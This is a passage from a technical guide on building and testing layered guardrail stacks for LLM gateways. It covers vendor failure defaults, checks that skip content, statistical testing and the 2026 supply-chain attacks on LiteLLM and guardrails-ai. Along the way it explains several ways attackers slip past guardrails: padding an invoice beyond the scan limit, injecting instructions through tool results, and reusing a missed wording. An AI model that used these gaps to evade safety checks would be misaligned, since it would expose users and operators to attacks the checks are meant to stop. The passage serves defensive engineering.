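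The time limit for a check can also be too short for the guardrail to answer. According to NeuralTrust, a security company whose product works with Portkey, Portkey waits three seconds by default for a check on an outside server. Fiddler, which makes guardrails that run behind LiteLLM, allows 12 seconds. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-120b averaged 2.46 seconds on jailbreaks and injections, so a three-second limit would probably cut off some of its verdicts.

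### What the products do by default

Each LiteLLM adapter has its own default for handling guardrail failures. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes an adapter that fails open, while the one in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* fails closed, as does LiteLLM's adapter for PromptGuard (a commercial service unrelated to Meta's model). LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails* describes an adapter that raises an exception (an error that interrupts the program) for rate limits and other failures. If a bank ran Cygnal and Vigil Guard on the same gateway with these defaults, the gateway would let requests through when Cygnal failed but block them when Vigil Guard failed.

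Some defaults let a message through even when the guardrail has flagged it. According to Portkey's *Guardrails* page, a new check runs alongside the model call and only records its result. The developer has to change two settings before the check can block anything. By default, Guardrails AI also logs a failed validation and returns the text unchanged. For more complex applications, the company recommends raising an exception instead.

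NeMo Guardrails is stricter about flagged text. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* explains that the toolkit's built-in rails return a fixed message instead of an answer. For at least one kind of internal error, the toolkit returns "Internal server error." by default.

| Software | Event | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM with Cygnal | No usable reply | Lets the request through |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Server unreachable | Returns an error |
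| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | Server unreachable | Blocks the request |
| LiteLLM with Enkrypt AI | Rate limit or other failure | Raises an exception |
| Portkey with an outside check | Timeout or error | Lets the request through |
| Portkey | A check flags the text | Records it and lets the request through |
| Guardrails AI | A check flags the text | Logs it and returns the text unchanged |
| NeMo Guardrails | A check flags the text | Returns a fixed message |

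Vendors disagree about whether failing open or failing closed is the better default. *Lightweight Safety Without the LLM Tax* (Gorripaty, 2026) calls failing open the safe default for TrueFoundry's gateway, because the gateway can distinguish an outage from a decision to block. That helps staff find the outage, but the request still reaches the model without the check that was unavailable.

A guardrail's own server can also fail open without the gateway detecting it. If one of Fiddler's internal checks times out or crashes, Fiddler's server still sends LiteLLM a normal reply, and by default the request proceeds. To fail closed in every case, a developer has to configure three settings: how LiteLLM handles an unreachable server, how LiteLLM handles other errors, and how Fiddler handles its internal failures.

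### Checks that never run

By default, LiteLLM runs a guardrail only on requests that name it, so even a correctly configured guardrail may check nothing. If a developer forgets the name in a new background job, the job's traffic goes unchecked. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* page adds that, since version 1.111.0, the gateway rejects unknown names when a developer assigns guardrails to an API key. Before that, a typo could assign a key a guardrail that didn't exist.

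Fiddler warns of similar traps in its own settings. Writing "pii: true" does not turn on the personal-data check, because the setting must be nested. Turning one check off without listing the others turns them all off. LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 also accept but ignore the setting meant to make errors block a request.

These faults are hard to notice because a chatbot with no guardrails still gives normal answers. LiteLLM can attach to each answer a record of which guardrails ran, and an application could refuse to show any answer whose record is empty. Streamed answers don't carry this record. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes a test call that runs sample messages through a pipeline and reports whether each step passed, failed or produced an error.

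### Text that no guardrail reads

A guardrail may also run without receiving the dangerous part of a request. Portkey checks only the last message. If the bank's application sent the text of an invoice as one message and the customer's question as the next, Portkey would check the question and pass the invoice to the model unchecked. Putting both in one message avoids this, but then a false alarm on the invoice also blocks the question.

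Agents create more of these gaps, because their requests contain tool calls and results as well as ordinary messages. Before version 1.97.0, LiteLLM didn't pass the results of tool calls to Fiddler's guardrail, although injected instructions often arrive in these results. Until version 1.103.0, it also didn't extract tool calls in the conversation history for input checks if the request used the message format of Anthropic's Claude Code. If an agent put a password in a tool call, it would send the password to the model again with every later request, and Fiddler's input check would not receive it.

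Long texts can also go unscanned. Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default, starting with the newest content, and skips any piece of text that doesn't fit. If a fraudster padded an invoice to 60,000 characters, Fiddler would skip it and, by default, still let it reach the model.

The bank could fail closed on long texts, but that would block some honest customers. It could also split the invoice into 30 pieces of 2,000 characters and check each one. That takes 30 calls instead of one, and if each harmless piece independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless invoice has a 26% chance of at least one flag. The guardrail may also miss an instruction that is split across two pieces, unless the pieces overlap.

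### Lost and late verdicts

Adapters can turn an error into a pass. The any-guardrail adapter for Llama Guard treats any reply that lacks the word "unsafe" as a pass, even if the reply is an error. In an example from Portkey's documentation, an invalid search pattern crashes a check. The check returns false, but the guardrail still passes overall because the setting that counts errors as failures is off.

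LiteLLM's adapter for Cygnal reads replies more strictly. It accepts only a number from 0 to 1 with no error flag, and treats anything else as a failed check. By default, a failed check lets the request through, so strict reading protects the application only if the developer sets the gateway to block requests when a check fails. With that setting, if the provider started sending its scores as text, the gateway would reject every request until someone fixed the adapter.

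The application can also overlook a verdict that the gateway reported correctly. When a Portkey check flags a message but the developer hasn't set the gateway to block it, Portkey returns the status code 246. Web software normally treats every code from 200 to 299 as success, so an application that doesn't check for 246 will handle the answer like any other.

Streaming can prevent an output guardrail from blocking an answer, even one it correctly flags. By default, LiteLLM forwards a streamed answer as the model writes it, while Fiddler's check runs only on the complete text, so the customer has already received the whole answer when the error arrives. Portkey also checks streamed answers only after they end, and takes no action on the result.

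LiteLLM has a mode that holds text back during streaming, but when Fiddler tested it with its own guardrail, the mode cut the answer short and ended with a connection error. Fiddler advises developers who need reliable enforcement to turn streaming off, although this means a longer wait.

### When one check changes the text for the next

The order in which guardrails run can change the outcome, even when each one works correctly. Suppose a customer pastes a password into a bank's chat, and the bank has one guardrail that masks passwords and another that blocks any message containing one. If the blocking guardrail runs first, it stops the message. If the masking guardrail runs first, it replaces the password with a placeholder, and the blocking guardrail then lets the message through.

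LiteLLM used to change that order when someone edited a guardrail, even if they changed only its description. Correcting a typing error could therefore have changed which messages the gateway blocked. LiteLLM's developers have since made the order stable.

Masking can also break the software that uses the text. If a guardrail replaced the address in a command to send an email, the agent would try to send the message to "[REDACTED EMAIL]". Fiddler therefore blocks tool calls that contain personal data or secrets instead of masking the sensitive text, so an agent with a legitimate reason to email a customer can't do so while that check is on.

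Some connections can't return masked text. When a developer links NeuralTrust's product to Portkey through a webhook (a web address where Portkey sends each message), the reply contains only true or false. NeuralTrust notes that a policy to mask text can then only allow or block it.

### Changes without notice

The provider of a hosted guardrail can replace the model behind it at any time, which can change the bank's error rates even though its code and thresholds stay the same. An upgrade can make a guardrail much worse, as Liu found with Protect AI's injection detector. Protect AI published the two versions separately, so developers could choose between them, but users of a hosted service that its provider keeps upgrading, such as OpenAI's, may not have that choice.

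A rise in false alarms is fairly easy to detect. If the rate went from 2% to 3%, the bank would block about 10,000 more legitimate requests a day, and customers would complain. A rise in misses produces fewer complaints, because attackers have no reason to report their success.

A change in the orchestrator can have the same effect even if the guardrail doesn't change. Since version 1.103.0, LiteLLM has also sent guardrails the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives a model, from requests in Anthropic's format. Anthropic's desktop application sends a long system prompt with every request, and LiteLLM warns that a strict injection filter can block it even when the user's text is harmless.

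Going back to a version before 1.103.0 would reopen the gap in scanning old tool calls, which that release also closed. LiteLLM has a setting that excludes system prompts from the scan. This removes the false alarms, but any untrusted text that the application has copied into the system prompt then goes unchecked.

Running a downloadable guardrail at a fixed version prevents unannounced changes to the model. But the bank then has to pay for the hardware, and the model won't get better at detecting new attacks until someone updates it.

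### Two malicious releases in 2026

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that others install. Attackers did this to two projects in this field in 2026, and both projects confirmed it.

The first was LiteLLM. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, an attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. The next day, Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned readers of a security mailing list that the code also installed a backdoor.

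Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, directly or through other software, may have received the malicious code. Users of LiteLLM's official container were safe because the container specifies the version of every component.

The attacker probably got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM used to scan its code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM did not restrict Trivy to a specific version. They believe a compromised copy ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and stole them. The company replaced its credentials, paused releases and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. On 30 March it announced a clean version, 1.83.0, from a new release process that separates security scans from publishing.

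Seven weeks later, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version 0.10.1 of the guardrails-ai package, according to the project's notice on GitHub, *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026). Security researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* describes about 15 added lines of code that downloaded and ran another program on Linux machines whenever an application loaded the package. It traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the attack to a worm that steals credentials and uses them to infect other packages.

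The project told users to return to version 0.10.0 and replace any credentials on affected machines. It also cancelled all keys for the Guardrails Hub on 13 May. It found no sign in its logs that user data had left through its own systems, but those logs would not record a theft from users' machines, where the malicious program ran.

Pinning the version number would have protected users from both attacks, as would waiting a day before installing any new release. Dholakia and Jaff plan a similar delay for LiteLLM's own dependencies. But a developer who stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack, would have a gateway that ignores one of the fail-closed settings and doesn't send tool results to Fiddler's guardrail. Developers who pin versions therefore still have to upgrade, and a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes.

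### Why attackers want the orchestrator

Both attacks targeted credentials, and an orchestrator holds unusually many of them. If the bank's gateway calls four hosted guardrails and two companies' language models, it needs six keys. An attacker who steals them can run up bills at all six companies and may be able to read data stored at some of them. An attacker who takes over the gateway can also read every prompt and answer, or change the rule so that the stack approves everything.

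Keys with fewer permissions limit the damage. Fiddler, for example, lets customers create a key that can call its guardrails but can't read the customer's monitored data or change settings. The bank can also keep the gateway on its own server, away from the machines that build and test its software. Using narrower keys gives staff more keys to manage, and if one expires under a fail-open setting, requests go through without that guardrail's check.

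### Prompts sent to several companies

Every hosted guardrail receives a copy of the text it checks. The bank uses four of them and a language model hosted by a fifth company, so it sends each customer's message to five companies. Each has its own rules for storing data and its own risk of a breach.

Some services receive more than a single message. According to LiteLLM's catalogue, its guardrail from Ovalix also sends attached files and the results of tool calls, and Rubrik's logs every request and response. Microsoft's Agent 365 guardrail records each tool call under the name of the signed-in user. These logs are a reason for some companies to buy the product, but the bank would need to tell its customers and regulators where the data goes.

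Masking personal data before sending text to the hosted guardrails reduces the exposure, but not if the orchestrator runs them in parallel with the masking to save time. Anything the personal-data detector misses also goes to every company that provides a hosted guardrail. Running all the guardrails on the bank's own machines avoids the problem but rules out providers that offer only a hosted service.

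### Abandoned and acquired projects

An abandoned guardrail can keep running for years. Cankurt points out, for example, that developers can still install LLM Guard from PyPI. Its injection scanner still returns verdicts, but they don't show that its makers stopped updating the model while attackers kept inventing new wording. The toolkit also doesn't support Python 3.13 or later, so an application that keeps using it has to stay on an older version.

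When a hosted service closes, as Perspective will at the end of 2026, an application that fails closed will start refusing messages, and someone will quickly find out why. An application that fails open will keep running without the check, and the only sign may be a line in a log.

Acquisitions can change a product's purpose even while the software keeps working. Portkey's new owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells its own guardrails and has a commercial reason to support them better than competitors' products. The team behind Guardrails AI now works for Harvey, so developers who rely on the Guardrails AI framework may have to repair it themselves, which its open licence allows.

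An acquisition can also make a stack less varied than it looks. Palo Alto Networks owns both Protect AI and Prisma AIRS. If an owner put the same detection model behind two of its brands, a bank that used both would pay twice, but the second product would catch nothing that the first had missed.

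## How can a developer test a stack before relying on it?

A small team can test a stack by writing the policy, collecting examples, holding some of them back, running every guardrail on the same examples, and then running the assembled stack.

### Preparing the examples

The team starts by writing down what the application should block, because it needs a policy to judge whether a verdict is wrong. The bank's policy would specify, for example, whether a customer may ask how cheque fraud works, and whether sending a request to a person for review counts as blocking it. Each clause needs its own test examples, since a guard model may not enforce a clause that was missing from its training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a clause that forbids an assistant from agreeing to a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, Llama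 Guard 3 and another classifier had detection rates about 12 percentage points lower for violations of this clause than for the violations covered in their training.

The harmless examples should be a random sample of the application's own traffic, because a threshold that suits one collection may not suit another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one classifier blocked 1% of a general set of instructions. At the same threshold, it raised the refusal rate from 8% to 26% on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones.

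A random sample of traffic won't contain enough harmful examples. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 contains about three. The team has to look for harmful examples in past incidents and complaints, and write more in the style of its own traffic. A test that used only messages the current stack flagged would leave out everything the stack misses. A miss rate measured on a hand-built set doesn't describe live traffic, as *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns about its own results.

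Two people should label each example separately. In one collection that Yang used, a second person relabelled 224 cases and disagreed with the original label on 31, which the project discarded. The bank would do better to keep its disputed cases in a separate list, because they show where the policy is unclear. The team should also remove any notes that describe an example. When Yang showed DeepSeek's model a human-written description alongside each cloud-related action, the model's misses fell from seven to zero.

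The team should hold back part of the collection from every provider until the final test, because guardrails can do much worse on unseen prompts, as Young found. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Protect AI's second injection detector had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data but scored zero on 200 other prompts. Memorisation may not fully explain the difference, because the harmful prompts in the second set are mostly plain requests for harmful content, which an injection detector is not designed to flag. The final test sends the held-back examples to the provider of any hosted guardrail, so the next test needs new ones unless the provider agrees not to keep them.

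### Running the guardrails, then the stack

The team sends every example to every guardrail, including those already in the stack, so that it can tell which misses they share. It records each guardrail's verdict, score, response time and version. The requests should also have the same form as in production, which may affect the verdicts. Yang's judges normally received ten actions at a time. When they judged about 100 of those actions again one at a time, between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed, though some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

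The developer can use these records to try different thresholds and rules for combining verdicts without calling the guardrails again. The final test still has to run the full stack, because guardrails that change the text can affect one another, as they did in the stack of seven safeguards. A full run also tests the adapters and the order of the checks.

A developer can also run the tests without guardrails to see which requests the language model would refuse anyway. Disconnecting each guardrail in turn shows whether the stack fails open or closed as intended.

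### Added catches and added blocks

For each candidate guardrail, the developer needs to count the harmful items it flags that the current stack misses, and compare that with the number of harmless items it flags that the current stack allows. Accuracy alone doesn't predict either number, as Yang's rule pack showed.

In this invented example, the bank tests two candidate guardrails on 500 harmful and 5,000 harmless items. Its current stack misses 50 of the harmful items and blocks 100 of the harmless ones. The bank will use the any-block rule with whichever candidate it adds.

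| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught alone, of 500 | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Harmless items flagged alone, of 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 75 (1.5%) |
| Added catches, of the 50 that the stack misses | 8 | 27 |
| Added blocks, of the 4,900 that the stack allows | 30 | 45 |
| Miss rate of the stack with the candidate | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| False-alarm rate of the stack with the candidate | 2.6% | 2.9% |

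Candidate A is better on both measures when tested alone, but the stack already catches most of what A catches. Candidate B adds more than three times as many catches as A, and 15 more wrong blocks.

The bank should then convert these counts to live traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the test. With one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, A would stop 16 more harmful requests and wrongly block about 6,000 more harmless ones. That is about 375 harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. B would stop 54 more harmful requests and wrongly block about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 167 for each. Even B may not be worth adding if a typical harmful request does little damage.

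Before buying B, the bank should check whether lowering a threshold in its current stack would catch as many of the 50 missed items as B does, with the same 45 extra blocks. If it would, the bank doesn't need another guardrail.

The number of catches a guardrail adds depends on what is already in the stack, so after adding one, the developer has to recalculate the counts for the remaining candidates. When Yang counted requests for review as catches, the rule layer added 22 catches to the three Claude judges but only 3 to any three-judge stack that included GPT-5.5.

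### How many examples are enough

If a stack catches all 300 harmful items in a test, its true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a joint miss rate of p, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. For n items without a miss, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items if the stack misses none, or about 4,700 if it misses one.

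A two-sided interval is slightly wider and gives about 1.3% for 300 items, the limit that applied to Qwen3Guard's false alarms in BELLS-O.

Few small teams can collect 3,000 distinct attacks. Rewriting 30 attacks 100 times each doesn't solve the problem, because a guardrail that misses one version will probably miss others like it. If all versions of an attack succeeded or failed together, the 3,000 items would be equivalent to only 30, and a test with no misses would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%. If the bank divides 300 items equally among ten kinds of harm, the same limit applies to each kind's miss rate, because each has only 30 items.

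When a test finds no misses, the usual formula for an error bar gives a width of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and standard statistical software can calculate both. With candidate B, the bank's stack missed 23 of 500 items, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 3.1% to 6.8% for the miss rate.

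*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test for comparing two candidates on a small number of shared items. The test uses only the items on which the candidates disagree. Suppose the stack misses 50 items, of which candidate A alone catches 3, candidate B alone catches 22 and both catch 5. If the candidates were equally good at catching such items, a split as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

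### Testing after launch

A developer can first have a new guardrail log its verdicts without blocking anything, while the existing stack continues to protect the application. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes this kind of trial for a checker that looks for fabricated content in an agent's output. On its first day, the checker mistook a repeated star-rating field for suspicious repetition, an error that would have recurred daily. The offline test had missed this error because it included only four harmless cases. After a same-day fix, the checker raised no flags for 26 days. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare on this traffic, but it doesn't show whether the checker would catch a real fabrication.

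People should also review a random sample of requests, including those that the stack allowed. The block rate can't show new misses because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful items that slip past a guardrail count as passed traffic. User complaints aren't a reliable substitute for sampling. Pinterest draws a daily sample from everything its users view, and in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between user reports and the share of views that went to forbidden content.

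Pinterest samples risky items more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose the bank allows 980,000 requests in a day. It reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1,000 of the other 970,000. Each harmful request found in the first group then represents 10 requests, and each one found in the second represents 970. If reviewers find six in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 60 harmful requests, but by the rule of three, the second group could contain up to 2,900 more. If reviewers found none in the second group for thirty such days, that limit would fall to about 97 a day, provided the traffic stayed the same.

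Reviewers' errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. If 0.1% of items are harmful and reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, about half of what they report is a mistake. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where f is the reviewers' false-alarm rate and r is the share of harmful items that they recognise. With f = 0.1% and r = 90%, a measured rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of 0.1%. Pinterest uses a language model as the reviewer, after checking it against majority votes of three people, and reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

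The developer should record which version of each guardrail answered every request, because providers can change a model without notice. The model that answers may differ from the one named in the configuration file. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and the log listed "deepseek-v4-flash" as the responding model every time. If a service doesn't report its version, the developer can send it the same small set of examples every day and check whether its verdicts change.

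After an update, the team should repeat the test with the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guardrail as damaged if its false-alarm rate on the same harmless items at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall can mean that the guardrail now flags fewer items of every kind, including harmful ones, so the team should compare misses too.

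Developers can also use two guardrails to get a warning without labeled data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends measuring how often two classifiers disagree on harmless traffic and raising an alarm when disagreement stays above that level. The second classifier was useful even when it came from the same model family as the first. This method can't detect an attack that both classifiers miss.

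Sandoval and Topcu instead use a guardrail's internal activity to estimate when its verdicts are wrong. In a simulation with Llama Guard 3, their monitor detected all ten new kinds of harm, but attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when it first raised an alarm. At the bank, that would be over 100,000 requests a day.

### CorrectGuard: checking verdicts without reading the text

Privacy rules may prevent the bank's staff from reading customers' messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses this problem with a second model, the evaluator, which estimates whether a guardrail's verdict is right. The Microsoft researchers ran each guardrail on labelled public data and trained the evaluator on records of the text, the verdict and whether the verdict was correct. In production, the evaluator would receive a new text and the guardrail's verdict. It doesn't need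 access to the guardrail's internals.

The researchers compared three kinds of evaluator: GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, smaller language models with further training, and small networks that read a numerical representation of the text. They used 13 datasets and held each one out in turn, so the evaluator always faced unfamiliar data. An evaluator that calls every verdict correct is exactly as accurate as the guardrail, so the gain in the table is the improvement over the guardrail's accuracy. In all three rows, the best evaluator used GPT-5.4.

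| Guard model | Its own accuracy | Best evaluator's accuracy | Gain | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 points | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 points | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 points | 9 of 13 |

These gains may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than the three guard models, since deciding whether a yes-or-no verdict is right amounts to classifying the text again. The researchers don't report how well GPT-5.4 would do as a guardrail. Granite Guardian showed no gain on two datasets, including OpenOrca, a collection of harmless requests that is probably the closest of the 13 to a bank's ordinary traffic.

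Other evaluators return the probability that a verdict is right, so the bank could accept the verdicts with the highest probabilities and send the rest to a stronger check. With the best evaluator for each guard model, the bank could accept between 23.8% and 36.1% of verdicts if it tolerated errors in 10% of the accepted ones, or between 37.5% and 52.0% if it tolerated errors in 15%.

The probabilities are unreliable. Even in the best case, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points, so the bank can't average them to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. All three guard models have downloadable weights. The researchers used them as stand-ins for closed services, none of which they tested. CorrectGuard also does poorly when even software isn't allowed to read the text. With only a scrambled fingerprint of each message, the change in accuracy ranged from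 a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1.

### Attackers who adapt and traffic that changes

The rule of three assumes that future harmful requests resemble a random draw from the same source as the test items, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. If a stack misses one harmful wording in 1,000, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

A guardrail that does well on ordinary harmful prompts can still fail against prompts written to get past it. One classifier in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* scored 0.93 out of 1 at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. But it blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from automated attacks on Vicuna, because the attacks moved its scores into the range it gave harmless text.

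The bank can hire people to attack the assembled stack and let them learn from each refusal. If they fail, the bank knows only that these people couldn't break the stack in the time they had, and a more patient attacker might still succeed.

The results also apply only to traffic like the sample, as the results for Yang's rule layer on cloud-related actions showed. If the bank adds a mortgage adviser or starts serving customers in Polish, its old test gives little evidence of how the stack will handle the new requests, and the team needs to collect examples of them before relying on it.
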